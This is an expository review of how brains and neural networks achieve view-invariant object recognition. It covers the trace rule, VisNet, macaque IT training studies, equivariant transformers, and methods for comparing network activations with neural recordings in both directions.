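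Many models of learning strengthen a connection when the cells on both sides of it are active together. The trace rule replaces the receiving unit's current activity with a running average of its recent activity. Zhang, Rolls and Feng (2026), in *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway*, write it as

$$\delta w_j = \alpha\, \bar y^{\tau} x_j, \qquad \bar y^{\tau} = (1 - \eta)\, y^{\tau} + \eta\, \bar y^{\tau - 1}.$$

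Here $x_j$ is the activity of input $j$, $w_j$ is the strength of its connection, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $y^{\tau}$ is the unit's activity at step $\tau$, and $\bar y^{\tau}$ is the trace. The constant $\eta$, typically 0.8, sets how slowly the trace fades.

Suppose a unit responds to the front of a cup with an activity of 1 and does not respond to the side. After the front view, the trace is 0.2. When the cup turns, the unit stops responding, but the trace is still 0.16, so the inputs that carry the side view become slightly stronger. After enough repetitions, the side view activates the unit by itself. With $\eta = 0$, the trace would keep no memory of the front view, and the connections from the side view would never grow. The rule does not use the identity of the object, so it would link a cup to a bowl just as readily if the two kept appearing one after the other.

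VisNet has four layers, which model V2, V4, posterior IT and anterior IT. They receive their input from filters that imitate V1. The units in each layer compete, and typically only about 1 percent stay active for a given image, so different units come to represent different things. The first layer does not use a trace when it learns, because it has to build detectors for arrangements of edges, such as the corner of an L, before later layers link views. Otherwise the model could confuse objects that contain the same edges in different arrangements.

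Earlier versions rescaled all of a unit's connections after every step to stop them from growing without limit, which is hard to imagine in a real neuron. The 2026 version, VisNet3, changes the rule to

$$\delta w_j = \alpha\, \bar y\,(x_j - w_j),$$

so a connection weakens when the unit has been active but that input is quieter than the connection is strong. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on nine objects in nine views each and scored how far the last layer gave matching responses to views of one object and unrelated responses to different objects. A perfect score is 1. The new rule averaged 0.92 over 20 runs, compared with 0.44 for the old rescaling. A version with 65,536 units per layer scored 0.85 with 100 objects and 0.50 with 800.

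VisNet3 was trained and tested on the same nine views, spaced 40 degrees apart. It therefore shows that a rule without labels or error signals can join familiar views into one response, but it doesn't test recognition from a new angle. The rules it compared differed in how connections weaken, not in the trace. Measuring what the order of the views contributes would require training the same model on the same pictures in shuffled order.

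In 2008, Nuo Li and James DiCarlo altered the succession of objects that monkeys saw. They showed the monkeys an object away from the centre of gaze and let them look towards it. When the object was at one chosen position, they swapped it for a different one while the eyes were moving, so the animal's experience linked two different objects. After an hour or two, IT neurons had begun to lose their usual preference between the two objects at that position, but not at a control position where no swaps took place. The trace rule predicts this kind of error. Because the experimenters controlled the swaps and recorded the same neurons before and after, the experiment supports the causal claim that a short period of altered experience can damage tolerance to position in adult brains. It did not test whether infant monkeys acquire their tolerance in the same way.

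### Object training in adult monkeys

Deliberate training has a different effect. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, compared three monkeys that had learned to tell eight objects apart with three that had not. The objects, including a bear, a chair and an aeroplane, appeared in random positions, sizes and poses on unrelated backgrounds. The trained monkeys' $d'$ rose from 0.50 to 2.82 during training. All six monkeys then passively viewed new pictures of the same objects during the recordings.

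Median object selectivity across recording sites was 63 percent higher in trained animals than in untrained ones. With 159 sites, a linear readout of the object reached a $d'$ of 3.31 in trained animals and 2.70 in untrained ones. A readout from untrained IT could also match the trained monkeys' behaviour, but it needed about twice as many sites. Sörensen and colleagues conclude that IT changes moderately and that most of the learning takes place in later areas.

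Training also increased information about the objects' size by 50 percent and about their horizontal and vertical position by about 21 percent each, although the task required the monkeys to ignore size and position. Information about rotation did not change significantly. Like the capacity measurements by Slatton and colleagues, the gains for size and position support DiCarlo and Cox's view that IT does not work by discarding information about viewing conditions.

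The benefit did not clearly extend to new objects. One trained animal's $d'$ for ten unfamiliar objects was 0.18 higher than an untrained animal's, with a 95 percent interval from −0.12 to 0.47. The gain for trained objects in the same two animals was 0.69. The data are therefore evidence against full transfer but are consistent with a moderate amount. Biscione and Bowers's convolutional networks did transfer their invariance, but they started with none, whereas an adult monkey already has years of visual experience.

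Nobody recorded from the trained monkeys before their training, so the animals might have differed from the start. Six monkeys can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a test that reshuffled only the animals could not give a p-value below 0.05. The paper's lower p-values must also depend on the many recording sites within each animal. Training probably caused the changes, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of recording sites.

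Sörensen and colleagues tested whether ordinary network training would have similar effects by training several hundred networks on the pictures the monkeys had seen. Of the 208 networks that reached the monkeys' accuracy, 59 matched the changes in IT on all three main measures. These 59 also came closest to matching the increases in position and size information. Three different training procedures produced such networks in similar proportions, so the match does not show which learning rule the brain uses.

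### Invariance by design

An engineer can also build an invariance into a network instead of relying on training. A scale-channel network, for example, runs identical copies of a network on the same image at several sizes, then takes the maximum or average of their outputs. If the first copy receives the image at normal size and the second at double size, a cup 100 pixels wide has the same effect on the first as a cup 50 pixels wide on the second. The pooling derivation applies, with its usual limits. A 25-pixel cup is too small for either copy, and a 70-pixel cup falls between the two sizes.

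Vision transformers are harder to adapt, because cutting an image into patches and giving each patch a code for its position both break the symmetry. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) redesigns each component so that the whole network is exactly equivariant to quarter turns and mirror images. The first layer applies every filter in all its turned and mirrored versions, which gives each patch one list of numbers per version. A quarter turn of the image moves the patches and reorders their lists in a fixed way. Later layers share weights to preserve this behavior.

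Attention needs no further change because it compares two patches by a dot product, which stays the same when both lists are reordered in the same way. The design therefore guarantees that attention weights are invariant, whereas *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* found them only approximately invariant in trained transformers.

Fu and colleagues give the same position code to all places that a quarter turn can exchange, so the four corners of a 14 by 14 grid of patches share one code. This can make the network too invariant. If each list depends only on its own patch and the network finally averages over patches, swapping the contents of just two corners scrambles the picture but leaves the output unchanged. A second version of the code avoids this problem by encoding the relative position of each pair of patches.

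Fu and colleagues report that built-in equivariance improves accuracy and uses data more efficiently across a range of tasks. It also holds for objects the network has never seen, and later training cannot erase it. But designers can build in equivariance only to changes whose effect on the image is known in advance, which excludes rotation in depth. Learned tolerance is approximate and specific to the changes in the training images, though it can extend to new viewpoints. Biscione and Bowers found this with single pictures, and Bonnen and colleagues found it with a network trained on several views of each scene.

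The success of a network with a built-in symmetry shows that the symmetry is useful for the task, but it isn't evidence that ordinary networks or brains contain such a mechanism. The training experiments show that a good deal of invariance doesn't require a special architecture, at least in convolutional networks, which already have equivariance to position built in.

### Separate codes for what and where

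Training methods that reward a network for giving similar activations to different crops of a photograph push it to discard position, while methods that make it rebuild the photograph push it to keep position. Zhao, Kiblawi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Visual Representations via Spatial-Semantic Factorization*, satisfy both demands by dividing the representation into two parts:

$$Z = LS.$$

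Each row of $S$ describes one thing in the image, and each row of $L$ gives how much of each thing a patch contains. If $S$ has one row for "cup" and one for "table", and the image is a strip of four patches with the cup in the second and table in the others, the rows of $L$ are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). If the cup moves one patch to the right, the second and third rows of $L$ swap and $S$ does not change.

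During training, a decoder learns to rebuild the image from the product $LS$, while a second objective rewards $S$ for staying the same across different crops. The rows of $S$ have no fixed order, so the method first pairs the most similar rows from the two crops. With 16 rows, a linear readout classified 79.1 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the decoder still rebuilt the images well. When Zhao and colleagues shifted a crop by 5 to 30 pixels, $S$ hardly changed, and $L$ changed steadily with the size of the shift.

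This shows that a network can learn an invariant code for content without losing information about position. But the design supplied the two parts and the training rewarded keeping $S$ constant, so we can't conclude that networks tend to find such a division unprompted. The division also covers only location in the image. Turning a cup until its handle is hidden changes what the patches show as well as where things are, so $S$ would have to change too.

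## Predicting brain activity from networks, and the reverse

A network can become invariant in a different way from the brain. To see how similar they are internally, researchers show the same images to an animal and a network and compare the responses. Nobody knows in advance which unit, if any, corresponds to which neuron, so the comparison can't rely on matched pairs. One standard method is to fit a model that predicts each neuron's response from the responses of the network's units. The other is to measure how different the responses to each pair of images are within each system, then compare those differences between the two systems.

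### Encoding models

An encoding model predicts a neuron's response from a network's activations. For neuron $n$ and image $x$, the prediction is

$$\hat r_n(x) = b_n + \sum_i w_{n,i}\, h_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, and the weights $w_{n,i}$ and the constant $b_n$ are specific to that neuron. This is the same weighted sum as in a linear probe, except that the target is a firing rate instead of an object's name. Researchers fit the weights on some of the images, predict the responses to the rest, and calculate the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

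A layer often has more units than the experiment has images, so the fit must be constrained. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* describes the procedure of Brain-Score, a public benchmark for such comparisons. Brain-Score reduces a layer's activations to 300 dimensions, fits the weights, and then reports the median correlation over all the neurons in an area.

Many researchers also correct for noise. Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with a neuron's responses, but those responses vary so much between showings of the same image that even a perfect model could reach only 0.8. The corrected correlation is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Its square, 0.56, is the share of the predictable variance that the model explains.

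The method became prominent in 2014, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained to recognise objects predicted IT responses well, even though they had not been trained on brain data. Earlier models had had little success predicting responses in V4 and IT. *STSBench* (Trepka, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls the study a landmark and cites later work in which early layers predicted V1 and later layers predicted V4 and IT. Yamins and colleagues also found that networks with better object recognition tended to predict IT better, which raised the hope that progress in computer vision would also produce better models of the brain.

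### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis needs no fitted weights. The researcher measures the distance between the responses to each pair of images, in both the network and the brain, and then correlates the two tables of distances.

For example, three images might show a cup from the front, the same cup from the side, and a bowl. Two network units might respond to these images with (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and two neurons might fire (10, 10), (10, 16) and (18, 10) times a second.

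| Pair of images | Distance in the network | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Cup from the front, cup from the side | 3 | 6 |
| Cup from the front, bowl | 4 | 8 |
| Cup from the side, bowl | 5 | 10 |

The brain's distances are exactly twice the network's, so the correlation is 1. The first unit and the second neuron both change when the cup turns, but the method works without pairing them. A second network with distances of 5, 4 and 3 would score −1, because it places the two views of the cup furthest apart. Three images give only three distances, far too few for a real test, but 100 images give 4,950.

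An encoding model can give a unit a weight of zero, whereas a table of distances includes every unit, and the units that vary most affect the distances most. However, the table does not predict how any particular neuron will respond. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) prefer fitted mappings because they expect a good model of the brain's mechanism to predict firing rates.

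### How a high score can hide a difference

Suppose an IT neuron fires equally for a cup from every side. An encoding model built on the four cup units can predict it perfectly by giving them equal weights, just as a linear probe could detect the cup. The fitting procedure pools the units here, and the network itself may never pool them.

A layer tuned to front views and a fully invariant layer can also produce identical tables of distances if the images show every object only from the front. The tables would differ only if the experimenter added other views.

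Some regions of human visual cortex respond mostly to faces, bodies or places, and some units in trained networks also prefer these categories. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* reports that these units lack the stable response profiles of the brain regions. Encoding models that use the networks' units still predict the regions' responses. The researchers fitted one set of these models without the category-selective units and another with only those units, and concluded that the units were neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. Information about faces can be spread over many units that do not individually prefer faces, and a weighted sum of their responses will recover it.

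*Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) compared how well vision models, language models and combined models predict activity in the visual cortex of four people and six macaques, using the same 1,000 captioned photographs. The pattern of results was markedly similar in the two species, so the success of language models at predicting brain activity in people does not necessarily mean that language has shaped human visual cortex.

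A language model given only captions can predict part of the activity in visual cortex without sharing any of the steps by which vision becomes tolerant to viewing conditions. The caption "a cup on a table" stays the same whichever way the handle points, so the model's representation of it is invariant to the cup's pose. That invariance comes from the person who recognized the cup and wrote the caption, and the model has no means of achieving it from an image.

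Photographs alone may not expose such differences, as the metamers of Feather and colleagues showed. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, synthesised images along the direction in which an encoding model predicts a neuron's firing will change. These images revealed differences in alignment that ordinary prediction scores had hidden. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) summarises a review by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that similarly recommends choosing or designing images for which competing models make different predictions.

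### Bigger networks and a plateau

If networks that recognize objects better also predict brain activity better, then making networks larger and training them on more data should keep improving their predictions. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025; first posted November 2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* by training over 600 networks. These included convolutional networks, vision transformers and a network with recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into earlier processing. Some were trained on one photograph per category and others on all of ImageNet.

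Gokce and Schrimpf fitted encoding models to recordings from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT, using 2,560 images. For V1 and V2, they used about 100 neurons each and 315 images of textures. They also measured behavioural alignment, or how closely a network's confusions between objects match those of primates. They scaled each score so that 1 is the maximum possible.

With $C$ for training compute, in units of $10^{13}$ operations, the fitted curves were

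$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}.$$

They give the following values:

| Operations used in training | Behavioural alignment | Neural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Neural alignment levels off at 0.48, while behavioural alignment keeps rising, but slowly. Halving its remaining distance to 1 takes about 100,000 times as much compute. The prediction that behaviour will eventually match perfectly is an extrapolation, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

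Adding training images raised neural scores more than adding weights did. IT gained more from scale than V4, and V1 gained least. Convolutional networks had fairly high neural scores even before training, so a good score is partly due to architecture. Transformers started lower and needed more data, but reached about the same level. Self-supervised training produced the same plateau, and adversarial training improved networks along the existing curve but did not move them above it.

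Even an excellent model of IT might score below 1, because an encoding model has to estimate many weights from a limited number of images. A plateau at 0.48 therefore does not mean that the networks are 48 percent of the way to matching a brain. A more realistic standard would be how well one animal's brain predicts another's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes judging both a model's behaviour and its internal activations against the natural variation between individuals.

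Later work suggests that the features a network learns still matter. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) compared 162 models and scored how far the dimensions of each model's representation recurred in the others. Models with more shared dimensions predicted macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. This is consistent with the plateau and gives researchers a property other than size to look for, though the correlation could partly reflect poor models that share little with the others.

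### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model can give zero weight to any unit that has no counterpart in the brain. Suppose a network has two independent units, one identical to a neuron and one that responds to grass, which does not affect the neuron. With weights of 1 and 0, the network predicts the neuron perfectly. Predicting the units from the neuron explains all the variance of the first unit and none of the second, an average of 50 percent.

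Muzellec and Kar made this reverse comparison in *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), and their full study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They recorded from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques. The monkeys performed 45 tasks that each involved telling one object from another, with 1,320 images in total. The ten objects, which included a bear, a face and a chair, form 45 possible pairs. Eighty people took the same kind of test. The researchers also used 300 outlines, drawings and other artistic versions of the objects, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

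The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units less well. The asymmetry appeared in AlexNet, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Exame (2026) reports that increasing a network's capacity, or optimising it for a single task, made its units harder to predict from the neurons, even though it made the neurons easier to predict from the network. If so, scaling can add features that the recorded neurons do not share.

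Muzellec and Kar then compared the tenth of network units that IT activity predicted best with the tenth it predicted worst. The worst-predicted units were also worse at predicting which objects people and monkeys would confuse or recognise, which suggests that the extra features are more than harmless additions to an otherwise brain-like code.

The link may instead arise because some units carry more information about the objects, while others respond mainly to backgrounds. Units of the first kind would be easier to predict from IT and would also predict behaviour better, without being brain-like in any more specific way. Muzellec and Kar found that IT neurons that another monkey's IT predicted well were also better at predicting human behaviour, which fits either explanation. Comparing best-predicted and worst-predicted units that separate the objects equally well would help to decide between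 the two.

### Whether the electrodes missed too much

Researchers can measure every unit in a network, but 288 sites are a tiny sample of IT. The missing features may exist in parts of IT that the electrodes didn't reach.

This could make prediction asymmetric even between two systems with identical content. Suppose IT and a network carry the same 1,000 independent, equally strong signals, and each site and unit is a random mixture of them. With enough units, the network predicts every site perfectly. The 288 sites cover only 288 of the 1,000 dimensions, so they explain about 29 percent of the variance of an average unit.

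Muzellec and Kar answer this by comparing monkeys with each other. York University quotes Kar as saying that the mismatch does not arise between one brain and another, and Exame reports that prediction between the two monkeys worked in both directions. If a sample of IT neurons is enough to predict another monkey's neurons, its failure to predict the network should not be due to sampling.

The answer is convincing only if the scores between monkeys are high as well as symmetrical. In the example, two monkeys with 144 sites each would predict each other equally well, but each would explain only about 14 percent of the other's variance. The electrodes may also miss the same kinds of neuron in both animals. A feature missing from both samples would then not affect the monkey-to-monkey scores, but it would still lower the brain-to-network score.

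The behavioural result offers some independent support for Muzellec and Kar. The animals' behaviour depends on their whole brains, so if the poorly predicted units corresponded to important IT neurons that the electrodes had missed, those units should predict behaviour well. Instead, they predicted it worse than the other units did. The electrodes could still have missed signals that matter less to the task.

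A researcher could check this directly by replacing the monkey with a second network. They would pick 288 units from one network, treat them as recordings, and try to predict all the units of another network trained in the same way. A low score would show that 288 units are too few, even when the two systems are similar. Kar and DiCarlo have taken a similar approach to differences between animals, using ResNet-50 activations to generate synthetic datasets for comparison with recordings from eight macaques.

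The type of mapping used for prediction can also lower a score. Thobani and colleagues trained copies of the same network from different random starting points and found that a linear mapping predicted one copy's middle layers only moderately well from another's. The cause was the last step in each layer, which squashes low values towards zero; before that step, the copies were almost linearly related. Predictions were much better with a mapping that undid the step, converted between the copies and then reapplied the step. The same step could account for part of a low brain-to-network score.

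Even so, the reverse direction can provide information that the usual one does not. Thobani and colleagues compared networks with human brain scans, including some networks that place units with similar responses near each other, as the cortex does. Predicting the brain from the networks hardly distinguished the networks, but predicting the networks from the brain favoured those with a moderate degree of this spatial arrangement. The brain data were the same for every network, so sampling alone cannot explain the ranking, though it may affect some networks more than others. Thobani and colleagues list the effect of sampling on this direction as a question for future work.

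### Making a network easier to predict

A follow-up by another group illustrates how much the reverse score depends on the shape of the network's code. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a self-supervised ResNet-50 with an added penalty on one layer. The penalty controlled how quickly the variance of the activations falls from the most important direction to the next. They described this by

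$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$. If $\alpha$ is 0, all directions matter equally. If it is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first. A larger $\alpha$ therefore concentrates the code in fewer dimensions.

They tested the network on existing recordings from 168 IT sites and 3,200 images. The variance that the neurons explained in the network's units rose from 12 percent without the penalty to 29 percent with the largest values of $\alpha$. Prediction in the usual direction became worse. Kostousov and colleagues combined the two scores as

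$$\frac{2R_{\text{fwd}}R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}} + R_{\text{rev}}},$$

which is high only if both are high, and this measure rose from about 20 to 31 percent.

Their own figures imply that the loss in the usual direction, which they call modest, is substantial. Putting 29 and 31 percent into the formula gives a forward score of about 33 percent after the change. The same calculation gives about 60 percent before it, or at least 44 percent allowing for rounding.

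A network can also get a higher reverse score without being a better model of IT. If every unit copied the same IT neuron, the brain would predict the whole network perfectly, but the network would be a terrible model of IT. Concentrating the variance in fewer dimensions is a milder version of this, and it makes prediction from a small sample of neurons easier whether or not the remaining dimensions are the right ones. The experiment does show that training can change the asymmetry, but it covers only one layer of one kind of network, and Kostousov and colleagues note that the penalty may change other properties besides $\alpha$.

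### Models small enough to read

An accurate encoding model may be as hard to understand as the neuron it predicts. To address this, Cowley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) compressed models of individual V4 neurons into versions small enough to inspect. A researcher can follow the weights in such a model, as Olah and colleagues did in InceptionV1. If the model responds to a dot anywhere within a certain area, the researcher can tell from the weights whether it pools over copies of a dot detector or does something else. The model's circuit remains a hypothesis about the neuron, because different circuits can produce the same responses.

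Another approach is to match single interpretable features to places in the brain. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of six vision networks, including CLIP and DINOv2. They used brain scans of eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. For each voxel, Mao and colleagues looked for the feature whose values across the photographs were most similar to the voxel's responses.

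The best match had a similarity of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. The average over voxels and people was only 0.24, even when matches could come from any of the six networks. The similarity measure is equivalent to a correlation, so the typical voxel shared about 6 percent of its variance with its best entry.

Choosing the best of many candidates inflates a match, but not enough to explain this one. For the CLIP transformer, each voxel was compared with about 150,000 entries. If those entries were unrelated to the voxel, the best would reach a similarity of only about 0.05 across 9,000 photographs. The actual best entry averaged 0.233, compared with 0.275 for a fitted encoding model, so one entry captured much of what the fitted model could predict. Noise in the scans lowers both averages.

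The matched entries also fit the brain regions they were matched to. For example, the photographs that most activated the entries most similar to voxels in a face region included faces. But Mao and colleagues left out the step that sets an entry's negative values to zero, so they compared each voxel with a direction in the layer rather than with a feature that is usually inactive. For most of the networks, they also used only a summary of the whole image. Because the photographs showed different scenes, a match does not show whether the voxel and the entry tolerate the same changes of view.

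### Testing for the same invariance

Differences between objects can dominate a prediction score so much that it barely measures how well a model predicts the effects of viewing conditions. Suppose a neuron fires 55 and 45 times a second for two views of a chair, and 5 and 15 times for two views of a cup. A model that predicts 50 for both views of the chair and 10 for both views of the cup has a correlation of 0.97 with the neuron, although it predicts no change between views. A model that predicts every change in the wrong direction, with 45 and 55 for the chair and 15 and 5 for the cup, has a correlation of 0.88.

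A better test would compare the predicted change in response between two views with the measured change. The first model would then predict no change, and the second model's predicted changes would have a correlation of −1 with the measured ones. Fitting the weights to some views and testing them on others would make the test stricter.

Such a test can also use rendered images. Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024), in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, rendered 3D objects from viewpoints all around them to test whether one predictable transformation describes how neural responses change when any object rotates. A researcher could fit the same kind of transformation to a network and check whether it changes the predicted responses as rotation changes the real ones.

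Comparing both directions can also help identify which system keeps more information about the view. A perfectly invariant network could not predict how an IT neuron's firing changes as a cup turns, which would lower its forward score. A network that kept pose details that IT discards could still predict IT, but IT could not predict those details. Linear readouts recover size and position better from IT than from V4, so greater invariance does not necessarily make a network more like the brain.

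How well networks predict IT activity also depends on when the response is measured. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues found that convolutional networks explained about 50 percent of the image-driven variance at the start of the IT response, but less than 20 percent between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared (*Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, 2019). For many difficult images, a linear readout of IT could identify the object only in that later period. Object identity across views also emerged late in Ratan Murty and Arun's recordings.

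*Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* reports that networks predicted IT responses less well when monkeys were performing a recognition task than when they were only looking, with a much larger drop for late responses. When IT responses were used to predict network activity instead, the overall difference between the two conditions was not significant. IT responses during the task also predicted behaviour better than those during passive viewing. A network may therefore match the early IT response well and still lack the processing the brain uses to recognise an object in a difficult view.
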